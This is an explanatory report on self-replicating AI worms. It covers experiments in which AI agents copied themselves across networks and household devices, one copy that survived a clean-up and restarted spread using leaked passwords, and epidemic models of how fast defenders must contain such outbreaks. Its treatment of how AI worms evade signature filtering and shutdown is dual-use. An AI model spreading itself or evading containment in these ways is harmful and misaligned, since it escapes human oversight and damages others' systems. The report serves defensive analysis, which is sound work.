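To run on a machine it can reach, the worm also needs a weakness it can use. John Halstead and Luca Righetti of GovAI argue that the main obstacle to a hugely damaging worm is finding an "elite exploit". An exploit is a method of attack that uses a particular flaw. An elite one works against widely used software without the victim doing anything, and lets the attacker run code with at least an administrator's level of control.

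Halstead and Righetti explain why each feature matters. If victims have to click a link or open a file, the worm spreads more slowly, many people never click, and defenders have a chance to warn the rest. If the worm can run code on a machine without prior access, it can install itself and start attacking others. High privileges help it spread and do more damage, such as destroying backups. The software must be widely used, or the worm soon runs out of victims.

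Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other people had used them to build both WannaCry and NotPetya. The builders evidently already had the other skills they needed, which suggests that they had lacked only the exploits. Between 1998 and 2005, by contrast, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti say better security has since made it much harder for individuals to do this.

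They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Both groups broadly agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other work of building such a worm, in many cases at least ten times harder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom had received an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's report before they answered.

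AI may be removing this obstacle anyway. The survey asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. They think AI did not yet enable this when they wrote, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would.

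Guan and colleagues argue that a worm doesn't need such an exploit, because theirs spread through weaknesses that are common in company networks. They add that each new infection costs the attacker nothing because it runs on stolen hardware. The attacker can therefore keep trying attacks that often fail, and many ordinary flaws together might let a worm reach as many machines as one extraordinary flaw would.

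Halstead and Righetti accept that this could happen. They say a worm might do comparable damage without an elite exploit by combining many weaker ones, relying on some user action, or changing its own code as it meets new defences. Their study leaves out these possibilities, which they say need more research. Their claim is compatible with the Toronto result because it concerns worms like those of 2017, while the Toronto result shows that a different kind of worm can work in one small and very vulnerable network.

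The disagreement is about how many machines have at least one ordinary flaw that a worm could find and use in a reasonable time. WannaCry could use the same attack on every unpatched Windows machine it reached, whereas a worm that relies on ordinary flaws has to study each target. The attacker doesn't pay for the captured GPUs, but they can do only so much computation in an hour, which limits how quickly the worm can study targets.

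Guan and colleagues have the better case on company networks, because an intruder who gets inside can often contact many machines, some of them old or badly configured. Their argument is much weaker for home computers. A gaming PC behind a router with its firewall on accepts few connections, and a worm can't use an ordinary flaw in a program it can't connect to. Even an elite exploit may be blocked, unless the flaw is in software that handles material the computer fetches from the internet, such as messages.

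If 1% of the 13 million PCs with enough memory are reachable and a worm could break into a tenth of those, it could reach 13,000 machines. If 5% are reachable and half of those are vulnerable, the number is 325,000. All four percentages are invented, but the 25-fold gap between the results shows that a count of graphics cards is of little use without good estimates of how many PCs are reachable and how many of those are vulnerable. People who leave a computer open to the internet by mistake may also be more likely to neglect its updates, in which case multiplying average shares would give too low a number.

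### Anthropic's test on household devices

In an October 12, 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman examined how far a worm could get with much weaker hardware than a gaming PC. They separately tested whether small models could work on cheap devices, whether those models could set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware, and whether an agent could copy itself through a network.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first test, which used 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to run the chosen model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, so each held one piece of the model and the boxes ran it together. They produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 300-word reply would take about 17 minutes. Saxton's much smaller model produced about 13 tokens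 per second on a single cheap computer, more than 30 times as fast.

The TV boxes show that a worm might not need any single machine with enough memory for the whole model. But the boxes were reliably connected to one another and stayed switched on for the test. In people's homes, every piece of the model would have to be on a machine that was online, and the pieces would have to exchange data over slower connections. The first filter therefore excludes fewer machines than a count of graphics cards suggests, but splitting a model this way makes it much slower.

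In the setup tests, a model with nine billion weights got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. A programmer has to prepare ordinary malware for each kind of device, but an AI model can work out some of the differences itself. Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The tests covered installing software on a device the agent could already use, so they don't measure whether it could break into one.

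The third test came closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, isolated them behind a firewall and placed an agent on one. The agent had to find the others, copy itself across and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines in four out of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

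The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the model directed the copying from a separate server. The devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both facts, described their result as an upper limit on real-world success, and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

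Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought this was still too generous. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and had shown no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, the agents had been told to spread, and the targets had no login. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

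Kurtzer's point about the instruction to spread matters least for containment, because a criminal who released a worm would give it the same instruction. The missing login matters more because it removed the third filter. The separate server matters most, because switching it off would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn that a real replicator would lack such a central weak point. Their TV boxes ran a model without such a server, but that model didn't spread. They have shown the main parts of a worm for household devices in separate experiments, but it remains uncertain whether one small model could do everything on the devices themselves.

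Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small open-weight models kept improving at their recent rate, one would match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and say that small replicators carrying their own weights might be possible soon after. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make systems harder to spread through while preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

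As of early December 2026, no small model in the published tests has met the forecast, which has a few weeks left to run. To meet it, a model with 30 billion weights or fewer would have to complete the same eight-machine test about as reliably as GLM-5.2 did. A good score on a general benchmark wouldn't be enough, because the small models in these tests could do the individual steps but failed to join them together. The test devices also required no login, so passing wouldn't show that such a worm could spread between homes. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the test with the model running on the devices, the devices' normal security switched on, and ordinary routers between them.

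## What do models of earlier worms say about stopping one?

Whether a worm outbreak grows or dies out depends on its reproduction number, the average number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect. Counting the machines the worm could infect isn't enough to predict this. Since the early 1990s, researchers have calculated the reproduction number with equations borrowed from epidemiology. They could test those equations on real outbreaks of two very fast worms, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003.

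### How an unopposed worm grows

The simplest model is the one that Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted to Code Red. Suppose that N machines are open to the worm at the start and that it has infected a share a of them, so there are N × a infected machines. While almost every target is still uninfected, each infected machine infects K others per hour. K is the infection rate. Later, some of the targets it finds already have the worm, and attacking them again achieves nothing. Only a share 1 − a of its finds are new victims, so its rate falls to K(1 − a). Multiplying the infected share by the rate at which each infected machine adds new victims gives the growth of the infected share:

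da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The left side is the speed at which a changes. Early in an outbreak, 1 − a is almost one, so growth is proportional to the number of machines already infected. The number of infected machines therefore grows exponentially, doubling in a time of about 0.69/K (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The worm spreads fastest when it has infected half the machines, then slows as fewer uninfected machines remain. This is the logistic equation, and it gives an S-shaped curve when the infected share is plotted over time.

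N doesn't appear in the equation, but it affects K. A worm that tries random internet addresses finds victims more often when more machines are susceptible. Patching half of the susceptible machines before the outbreak therefore halves K.

### What happens when people clean machines

In the logistic equation, infected machines stay infected forever, so the worm always ends up with all of them. To include the defenders, subtract the machines they clean or disconnect, with g as the removal rate:

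da/dt = K a (1 − a) − g a

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM were among the first to apply an equation of this form to computer viruses, according to *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008).

A machine stays infected for an average of 1/g days, where g is the daily removal rate, so a rate of 0.1 means ten days. Early in the outbreak, it infects K others per day, or K/g in all, which is the reproduction number. When the infected share, a, is very small, the equation reduces to da/dt = (K − g)a, so the share grows if the reproduction number is above one and shrinks if it is below one. To shrink the outbreak, defenders must remove the average infected machine in less than 1/K days, the time it takes to infect one other.

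If the reproduction number is above one, the worm spreads until new infections balance removals. This happens when K(1 − a) = g, so the infected share settles at 1 − g/K.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a worm spreads from each infected machine to one new machine every two days, so K is 0.5 per day. The rows differ only in how fast people clean up infected machines.

| Removal rate per day | Average time infected | Reproduction number | Early in the outbreak | Steady infected share |
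|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forever | No limit | Doubles every 1.4 days | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 5 | Doubles every 1.7 days | 80% |
| 0.25 | 4 days | 2 | Doubles every 2.8 days | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 days | 1.25 | Doubles every 6.9 days | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40 hours | 0.83 | Halves every 6.9 days | 0% |

If defenders clean machines in four days instead of ten, the worm still doubles about every three days and ends up with half of the machines infected. Much of the slowing happens when the cleaning time is close to the threshold for containment. Even in the last row, where defenders have contained the worm, infections would take about three months to fall from 10,000 to one.

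Defenders can also combine measures. Patching half of the susceptible machines in advance would cut the reproduction number in the second row from 5 to 2.5, and cleaning infected machines in four days would cut it to 2. Doing both would cut it to 1, so a little more of either would contain the worm. Patching alone would contain it only if it covered more than 80% of the susceptible machines.

The steady share in the table assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the same worm again at once, which is often untrue. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, object that this assumption fits a single worm badly because a cleaned or patched machine is more likely to be immune. If removal makes machines immune, the threshold at the start is the same, but the outbreak dies out instead of settling at a constant level. Code Red fell somewhere in between. Restarting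 a computer erased the worm from its memory but left the security hole open, and the worm reinfected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. An AI worm that could return through a different hole would fit the assumption more closely.

Some evidence for the threshold predates internet worms. IBM recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand office PCs for six years. These viruses spread when people exchanged disks or programs, so they were much slower than worms. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, report that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold.

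IBM's records also include a near-experiment on the removal rate. In early 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on huge numbers of PCs on March 6. People rushed to buy antivirus software and found far more viruses of other kinds than copies of Michelangelo. Reported incidents then fell for a few months before rising again. White and colleagues call the later rise complicated, but the equation predicts roughly that pattern if people clean up very thoroughly for two weeks and then return to their old habits.

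### Code Red

The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red* (2002). It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software for which Microsoft had released a patch 23 days earlier. Each infected machine tried about 11 addresses a second, chosen at random from the whole internet, so researchers could estimate the size of the outbreak from the attempts that reached blocks of unused addresses.

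A version released a week earlier had hardly spread. Because of a programming mistake, every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so new copies kept attacking machines that earlier ones had already tried. The logistic equation assumes that each copy searches independently, so it would not have predicted that version's spread.

The equation worked well for July 19. *Code-Red* (2001), which Stuart Staniford posted to a security mailing list that night, gave a first version of the model with K at about 1.8 per hour. Moore and colleagues later fitted a K of 1.6 per hour to their own measurements, which is close for two estimates from different data.

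The logistic equation stopped fitting the data in the last few hours before midnight UTC, when Code Red was programmed to stop spreading. Attempts per hour were already falling, but the infected share can only rise in the equation, so it left something out. Staniford and colleagues thought the worm had nearly run out of victims, but that would explain a plateau, not a decline.

Zou and colleagues added two factors. One is human action, which takes infected machines out of circulation and also protects machines the worm hasn't reached yet. The other is congestion. The flood of attempts to strange addresses filled the memory of some routers and made them restart, which slowed the worm down. In their two-factor model, the number of infected machines, I, changes like this:

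dI/dt = β S I − γ I

Here S is the number of susceptible machines, γ is the removal rate, and β is the infection rate for each pair of infected and susceptible machines. S falls when the worm infects a machine or an owner patches one, and owners patch faster as more infections make the news. β falls as the worm's traffic fills the network. In the version fitted to Code Red, β is proportional to the cube of the uninfected share, so it has dropped to 42% of its starting value (0.75³) once a quarter of all machines are infected. The number of infected machines peaks when β × S has fallen to γ.

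This curve matches the late decline. Zou and colleagues calculate that Code Red had infected about 60% of the susceptible machines online by 19:00 UTC. Under the simple model, it would have infected nearly all of them by then, so a forecast from that model would have overestimated the damage.

The 60% is a plausible estimate rather than a count, and the evidence for human action is weaker than the model's good fit suggests. Zou and colleagues point to more than 150,000 infected machines that had gone quiet before midnight. Moore and colleagues report that most of the machines that went quiet did so in the last hour, and they attribute the large rise to the worm's built-in stopping time, so owners had probably dealt with fewer machines than the 150,000 suggests. Zou and colleagues also chose the model's settings to match the data and had no way to work out the settings for a new worm in advance.

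Code Red began spreading again on August 1 because some infected machines with inaccurate clocks had kept it alive. Staniford (2001), in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, fitted a rate, K, of about 0.7 per hour the same day and inferred that a little less than half as many machines were vulnerable as in July. Moore and colleagues measured a smaller drop. They tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day and found that only about a third had the patch when the second outbreak began. They also saw 275,000 addresses spreading the worm on August 1, more than three-quarters of the July figure. Something else must have caused part of the slowdown, perhaps the filters that some internet providers had set up in the meantime. K combines everything that affects how fast a machine infects others, so we can't tell the cause of a slowdown from a lower K alone.

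### Slammer

The Slammer worm spread too fast for people to respond. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software disclosed six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines in total.

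The team equates the 8.5 seconds with an infection rate of seven per minute, but the logistic equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds at that rate. The published figure looks like the inverse of the infection rate (1/K), which is the time one machine takes to infect one other. That time is longer than the doubling time because it ignores the machines that new victims infect in the meantime. The same seems to be true of the team's 37 minutes for Code Red, since the doubling time at 1.6 infections per hour would be 26 minutes. Anyone calibrating a model with these well-known doubling times should check which quantity they represent.

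The difference hardly matters for defenders. Even if owners had disconnected infected machines after an hour on average, at seven infections per minute the reproduction number would still have been 420 and the steady infected share 99.8%. Many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within the hour. This relieved the congestion but "did nothing to limit the worm's spread" (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003), because almost every susceptible machine was already infected.

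Slammer also departed from the simple curve, almost entirely because of congestion. If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, the logistic equation predicts 90% infection in less than three minutes. Slammer followed the curve closely at first. After about three minutes, infected machines were together sending 55 million infection attempts per second, and many networks had no capacity left. Growth slowed because new copies had to compete with old ones for the same connections. Zou and colleagues had published their model two months before Slammer appeared, and the worm fits half of it very well. The infection rate fell as the worm spread, but people acted too late to make a difference.

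### How fast would filters have to react?

If people are too slow to stop a worm, network equipment might block it automatically. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly such a system would have to react and how much of the internet it would have to cover.

The researchers simulated a worm resembling Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. The researchers varied the reaction time, the time needed to detect an infection, tell every participant about it and start blocking. They called a defence completely effective if it held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours. They ran each setting at least 100 times and judged it by the 95th percentile, a bad case that only one run in 20 exceeded.

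They compared two kinds of filtering. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines that defenders have identified as infected. Content filtering blocks traffic containing a signature, a pattern of data that identifies the worm, whichever machine sends it. With every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering worked if it was under two hours.

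The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number, which is the average number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect. With the simulation's settings, an infected machine takes just under 20 minutes to find one victim. Blacklisting lets each machine attack until the reaction time has passed, so a reaction time above 20 minutes pushes the reproduction number over one, and the worm would eventually infect everything. The real Code Red spread somewhat more slowly than the simulated one. At the fitted rates of 1.6 to 1.8 new infections per infected machine per hour, defenders would have had a little over half an hour.

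Content filtering gives defenders more time to respond than blacklisting does. The worm spreads freely until they distribute its signature, but that one signature then stops it everywhere. With blacklisting, they have to catch each newly infected machine separately.

Faster worms leave much less time to react. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second, blacklisting must react within three minutes to hold the infection to 10%, and content filtering within 18. (The paper elsewhere gives the 18 minutes for a 1% limit, but 10% fits its other results better.) At 1,000 addresses a second, content filtering must react within two minutes.

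Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They used a map of the internet's routes from the morning of the Code Red outbreak, with 11,582 separately run networks, and placed the machines that Code Red had really infected on it. With content filtering and a two-hour reaction time, they found:

- If three-quarters of the networks filtered traffic at the borders of their customers' systems, the worm still reached more than 25% of the vulnerable machines in a day.
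- If the 20 best-connected internet providers filtered everything passing through them, it reached only a minority.
- If the 40 best-connected providers did so, it reached less than 5%.

A few large internet providers do more to contain a worm than thousands of small networks because they carry other networks' traffic. The ten best-connected providers are on almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

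The 100 best-connected providers could not stop a worm ten times as fast from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly they reacted. They covered 98.9% of the routes between these machines, and the worm spread through the rest. Moore and colleagues concluded that it would be very hard to build a system that prevents widespread infection.

The simulation leaves out the cleaning of infected machines, which makes the result look worse for defenders than it is. Blocking 98.9% of the routes cuts the infection rate to about a ninetieth. The average time an infected machine needs to find one victim would rise from 20 minutes to about 30 hours for the simulated Code Red, and from two minutes to about three hours for the faster worm. An organisation can't find and disconnect a computer in 20 minutes, but many could do it in 30 hours. This calculation is rough, because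 the unblocked routes probably run mostly inside single networks, where machines infect their neighbours more easily than distant ones. Even so, filters that fail to stop a worm may slow it enough for people to stop it by disconnecting infected machines.

The same reasoning applies to limits on how many new machines a computer may contact per second. Moore and colleagues say that such limits could slow a worm up to tenfold but would leave its growth exponential, which is true if nobody cleans infected machines. If people do clean them, cutting K to a tenth also cuts the reproduction number to a tenth, which would be enough to contain any of the worms in the table above.

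Content filtering relies on every copy of the worm containing the same recognisable data, a weakness that matters more for AI worms than it did for Code Red. Moore and colleagues note that if each copy looked different, defenders would need a separate signature for every infected machine, and content filtering would work no better than blacklisting. An AI worm that writes its attacks as it spreads might vary almost that much. Defenders could still look for other patterns, such as the traces the Toronto worm leaves.

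### Counting attempts instead of minutes

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) expresses the threshold as a number of infection attempts per machine, which doesn't depend on the worm's speed. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one random attempt in 11,930 succeeds. If no infected machine can make more than 11,930 attempts before someone stops it, each infects at most one other on average, and the outbreak is certain to die out eventually. For Slammer, with an assumed 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 35,791 attempts. An average infected machine made that many in about nine seconds.

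Sellke and colleagues propose capping the number of different addresses that any computer may contact over several weeks. With a cap of 10,000, they calculate a 99% chance that a worm like Code Red would infect fewer than 360 machines in all. The cap would work without anyone detecting the worm first, and traffic records from a US national laboratory suggested that ordinary users would rarely reach it. In *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) describe a much stricter method, designed for network hardware, that stops a computer after fewer than ten suspicious connection attempts, with very few false alarms.

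Either limit would have been more than enough to stop a worm that searched the whole internet at random. Inside an organisation, vulnerable machines may occupy a much larger share of addresses. If that share were one in five, a worm would need five attempts on average to find a victim, and a limit of ten would leave its reproduction number at two. A worm that already had its neighbours' addresses would need even fewer attempts.

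### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume to some degree that machines mix uniformly, meaning any infected machine is equally likely to attack any other. When contact is local, spread can be much slower. White and colleagues found that viruses took months or years to become widespread, and attributed this to people exchanging disks mainly with the same few others. An infected computer's usual contacts soon had the virus too, which left it with no new machines to infect while many computers elsewhere were still uninfected.

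A few well-connected machines can have the opposite effect, making a worm harder to contain. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold for networks of any shape. It depends on the largest eigenvalue of a table showing which machines are connected. The larger this number is, the faster defenders have to clean machines to contain the infection. If every machine has the same number of connections, the eigenvalue equals that number, but if some have many more than others, it can be far above the average. Suppose a server is connected to 100 PCs that have no connections to one another. The average machine has about two connections, but the eigenvalue is ten, so an estimate based on the average would understate the required cleaning rate by a factor of five. The server can catch the infection from any PC and pass it to all the others, so protecting the server would stop the spread.

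The models also assume that the set of vulnerable machines changes only when people clean or patch them. Code Red didn't fit this assumption. The number of active infections rose at about eight o'clock each morning, local time, and fell in the evening, because many of the infected "web servers" were office computers whose users probably didn't know they were running one. The machines' addresses also changed. Moore and colleagues counted two million infected addresses in the first half of August, but never more than 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. Using the larger number in the equation would have led to a serious overestimate of both the outbreak and the work needed to end it.

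Chance matters too, especially at the beginning. In *Internet Quarantine*, the simulated worm had infected 55% of its targets after four hours on average, but in one run out of 20 it had infected more than 80%, because a few early copies happened to find victims quickly. Zou and colleagues found almost no variation between 100 runs of their simulation, but they started with ten infected machines and had each one find new victims at nearly fixed intervals early on, which removed most of the luck. An outbreak whose reproduction number is above one can also die out by chance, if someone cleans the first few machines before they infect any others. The equations are therefore least reliable when only a handful of machines are infected, which is also when stopping a worm would take the least work.

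Finally, Staniford and colleagues gave every infected machine the same infection rate, whatever its processor or internet connection, which they knew was an approximation. It caused little error for Code Red, because an infected machine spent most of its time waiting for replies from addresses where there was nothing to infect, and a faster processor would not have made the replies come sooner.

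## What changes in those models when each attack needs AI computation?

An AI worm spends most of its time waiting for a language model, so the infected machine's processor matters a great deal, whereas it hardly mattered for Code Red. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target, according to Guan and colleagues, and took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. By comparison, Slammer infected 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet in ten minutes.

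The threshold for containment is still a reproduction number of one. The simplest models treat the infection rate, K, as constant, but an AI worm's rate depends on how much computing power the worm has captured and which machines it has left to attack.

### Slow attacks and repeated failures

In the classical models, an attempt on a vulnerable machine always succeeds, and an attempt on any other address takes the worm a fraction of a second. Every attempt by the Toronto worm took a lot of computation, and most failed.

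Across Guan and colleagues' 15 runs, the worm made 996 attempts to capture a machine and succeeded in 337, or about 34%. The team reports 44%, probably because it leaves out attempts in which the worm never found the machine's weakness. The worm captured the easiest machine in all 15 attempts, but it captured each of the two hardest only once, in 54 and 49 attempts. The six hardest machines took up 31% of the attempts but provided only 6% of the captures, so a machine that is difficult to enter can slow the worm even if it isn't fully secure.

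Better security also achieves less when a worm can attack the same machine repeatedly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which models harmful text spreading among AI trading agents, calculates the reproduction number by multiplying the number of agents each infected agent reaches by the chance of infecting each one. Halving that chance halves the reproduction number if the attacker gets one try per target, but a worm can try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of success. The worm then has an 87% chance of capturing the machine within five attempts. If the owner halves the chance per attempt, the worm still has a 60% chance within five. It needs twice as many attempts on average, which gives the owner more time to notice it but no lasting protection.

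The limit described in the previous section is the number of attempts an infected machine can make before it infects one other on average. It was 11,930 for Code Red and about three in the Toronto network, because every machine there had a weakness. No administrator could cap ordinary traffic at three contacts per computer. But the simulated Code Red made its 11,930 attempts in 20 minutes, whereas three attempts by the Toronto worm took many hundreds of model calls.

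### Targets that become vulnerable during the outbreak

The classical models start with a fixed number of susceptible machines, and that number falls as the worm infects some and owners patch others. With an AI worm, the number can also rise.

Stolen passwords are one reason machines become susceptible after a worm starts spreading. The worm could enter five of the 33 Toronto machines only with a password from another machine, so those five became susceptible when it captured the machine that held the password.

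An accident showed how large this effect can be. In one run, the researchers left a file of administrator passwords for the test network in the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down all the copies except one they missed, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

The team excluded this run from its main results, but it is the closest that published tests of this worm come to a clean-up. The clean-up failed partly because the passwords still worked, so the cleaned machines were as easy to enter as before. Matsuoka lists revoking stolen logins among the measures that would still block the worm's routes, along with patching, isolating infected machines and dividing up the network.

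Newly published flaws can also add targets. The Toronto worm exploited three that became public after its model's training ended. Outside the laboratory, attackers were using one within ten hours of its disclosure, and someone published attack code for another before most versions of Linux had a patch.

However, only one of the three flaws lets an outsider into a machine. The other two give full control to someone already inside, and Guan and colleagues note that a worm doesn't need full control to copy itself. Those two could therefore make an infection more damaging without adding many susceptible machines. GovAI considers the need for elite exploits the main obstacle to a hugely damaging worm, but neither of these two flaws is an elite exploit. A count of all newly published flaws would greatly overstate how fast the number of susceptible machines grows.

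### Five days to reach half the network

In the Toronto outbreak, the average number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off as the worm was left with the hardest targets. This differs from the S-shaped curve of the logistic equation, which starts slowly and accelerates.

A logistic curve can still be forced through two points, with one of 33 machines infected at the start and half infected on day five. In the logistic equation, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines grows exponentially. Here it goes from 1:32 to 1:1, which is five doublings in five days, so the number of infected machines would double about once a day early in the outbreak. The table compares this curve with a straight line through the same two points.

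| Day | Infected machines, logistic curve | Infected machines, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 26.4 | 22.7 |

By day seven, the worm had installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, fewer than either curve gives. The curves differ far more over longer periods. With unlimited targets, a one-day doubling time would turn one infected machine into about a million in 20 days, while the straight line would give 63. Neither number is a forecast, because the experiment can't show which pattern a larger outbreak would follow.

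Straight-line growth has no fixed doubling time. At 3.1 new machines a day, going from one machine to two takes about eight hours, but going from eight to 16 takes two and a half days. The "one day" doubling time comes from the choice of curve and does not describe how the worm spreads.

The network was also too small to show a long early phase, because the worm would have infected nearly every machine after five doublings. On the internet, the worm would spend much more time searching for targets and attacking machines it couldn't enter.

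The shared pool of GPUs may have made the worm spread too fast early on and too slowly later. Each run could send about ten requests to the model at a time, while a single GPU in the pool could handle only three to six, so the worm started with more computing power than one captured machine would have provided. But the pool did not grow when the worm captured a machine that represented a GPU host.

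A fixed supply of computing power could produce straight-line growth by itself. If the AI model can support only a limited number of attacks a day, extra copies of the worm wait longer for answers. The totals fit this explanation. The worm made about 66 attempts per run, so if the number of copies rose steadily from one to 20 over the week, each copy made slightly less than one attempt a day.

The worm may also have been running out of easy targets. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of text that spreads between AI agents, found roughly linear growth for a similar reason. Agents infected early passed the text on to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but this number fell below one as uninfected agents became scarce. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the Toronto experiment in a larger network where the worm has to run its model on the GPUs it captures.

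The other published timing is much shorter but no better as a forecast. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the three jumps between countries took an average of 54 minutes each. That average covers only successful copies to targets chosen in advance, so it leaves out the time a worm would spend searching for targets and on failed attempts.

### How fast would defenders have to clean?

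Defenders can calculate the cleaning speed they need if they know how fast an outbreak doubles when nobody cleans anything. To contain it, they must clean the average infected machine in less than 1/K, the time it takes to infect one other. The doubling time, T, is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K, so containment requires:

average infected time < T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T

Slow attacks, failed attempts and the time a copy needs to set itself up don't require separate corrections, because they already make T longer.

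| Outbreak | Doubling time | Longest average infected time that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, published figure | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, published figure | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Illustration of an AI worm that takes "days" to double | 2 days (assumed) | 2.9 days |

As the previous section explained, the published figures for Slammer and Code Red may be the time one infected machine takes to infect another. In that case, the time limits were 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, still far too short for people to meet.

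The last row illustrates Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a worm on household devices might be slow, "with a doubling time of days". They did not measure an outbreak, and the row's doubling time of two days is an arbitrary choice. A doubling time of one day would leave defenders 1.4 days, and a doubling time of four days would leave them 5.8 days.

The speed of the hardware makes "days" plausible. The 15 TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's test would together need about 17 minutes to write a 300-word reply. If an attack required 200 such replies, each attempt would take more than two days and could still fail. This is only a check on the order of magnitude, because a worm that used the same simple weakness on every device would need fewer replies.

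Meeting the limit exactly would only keep the number of infected machines level. With a two-day doubling time, defenders who wanted to halve the outbreak every week would have to reduce the average time a machine stays infected to 2.2 days. A few neglected machines can keep the average too high even if most are cleaned quickly. If owners cleaned 90% of infected machines after one day and left the other 10% for 30 days, the average would be 3.9 days and the outbreak would keep growing.

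How often defenders check their machines also matters. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) models this for containers, the isolated packages in which companies run much of their software. It compares the time between automatic checks with the time an attacker needs to break into one container and spread to another.

The same comparison works for the two-day example. If defenders checked every machine every four days and immediately cleaned each infection they found, a machine would stay infected for two days on average, which is short enough to contain the worm. If each check missed half of the infections, the average would rise to six days, which is too long to contain it.

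Defenders usually respond harder as an outbreak grows, so a constant removal rate is also unrealistic. In *E-UDE* (2026), a model of malware in company networks, the response strengthens as more devices are infected, and infected devices are then removed faster. Slammer infected almost every vulnerable machine before defenders could respond. A worm that doubled every two days would take nearly two weeks to grow from ten machines to 1,000, which would give defenders time to organise. But if they wait until the outbreak is large, they will have more machines to clean.

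Text that spreads between AI agents requires much more thorough cleaning. Zhang and colleagues projected how their worm would spread if each agent contacted five others per cycle. With 5% of infected agents recovering per cycle, about 95% stay infected even if they use the most resistant model tested. Their equations imply that containing the worm would require cleaning two-thirds of infected agents every cycle if agents use that model, and 81% if they use the most vulnerable one. An infected agent can pass on the text in an ordinary message, whereas the Toronto worm needs a long technical attack for each machine.

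A limit of 2.9 days gives people time to act, but it is still hard to meet. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemiology to ransomware, puts the historical median time from break-in to detection at about 200 days. The security company Mandiant reported a median of ten days for 2023. An organisation that took even ten days to detect the two-day worm would not contain it, however quickly it then cleaned the machines.

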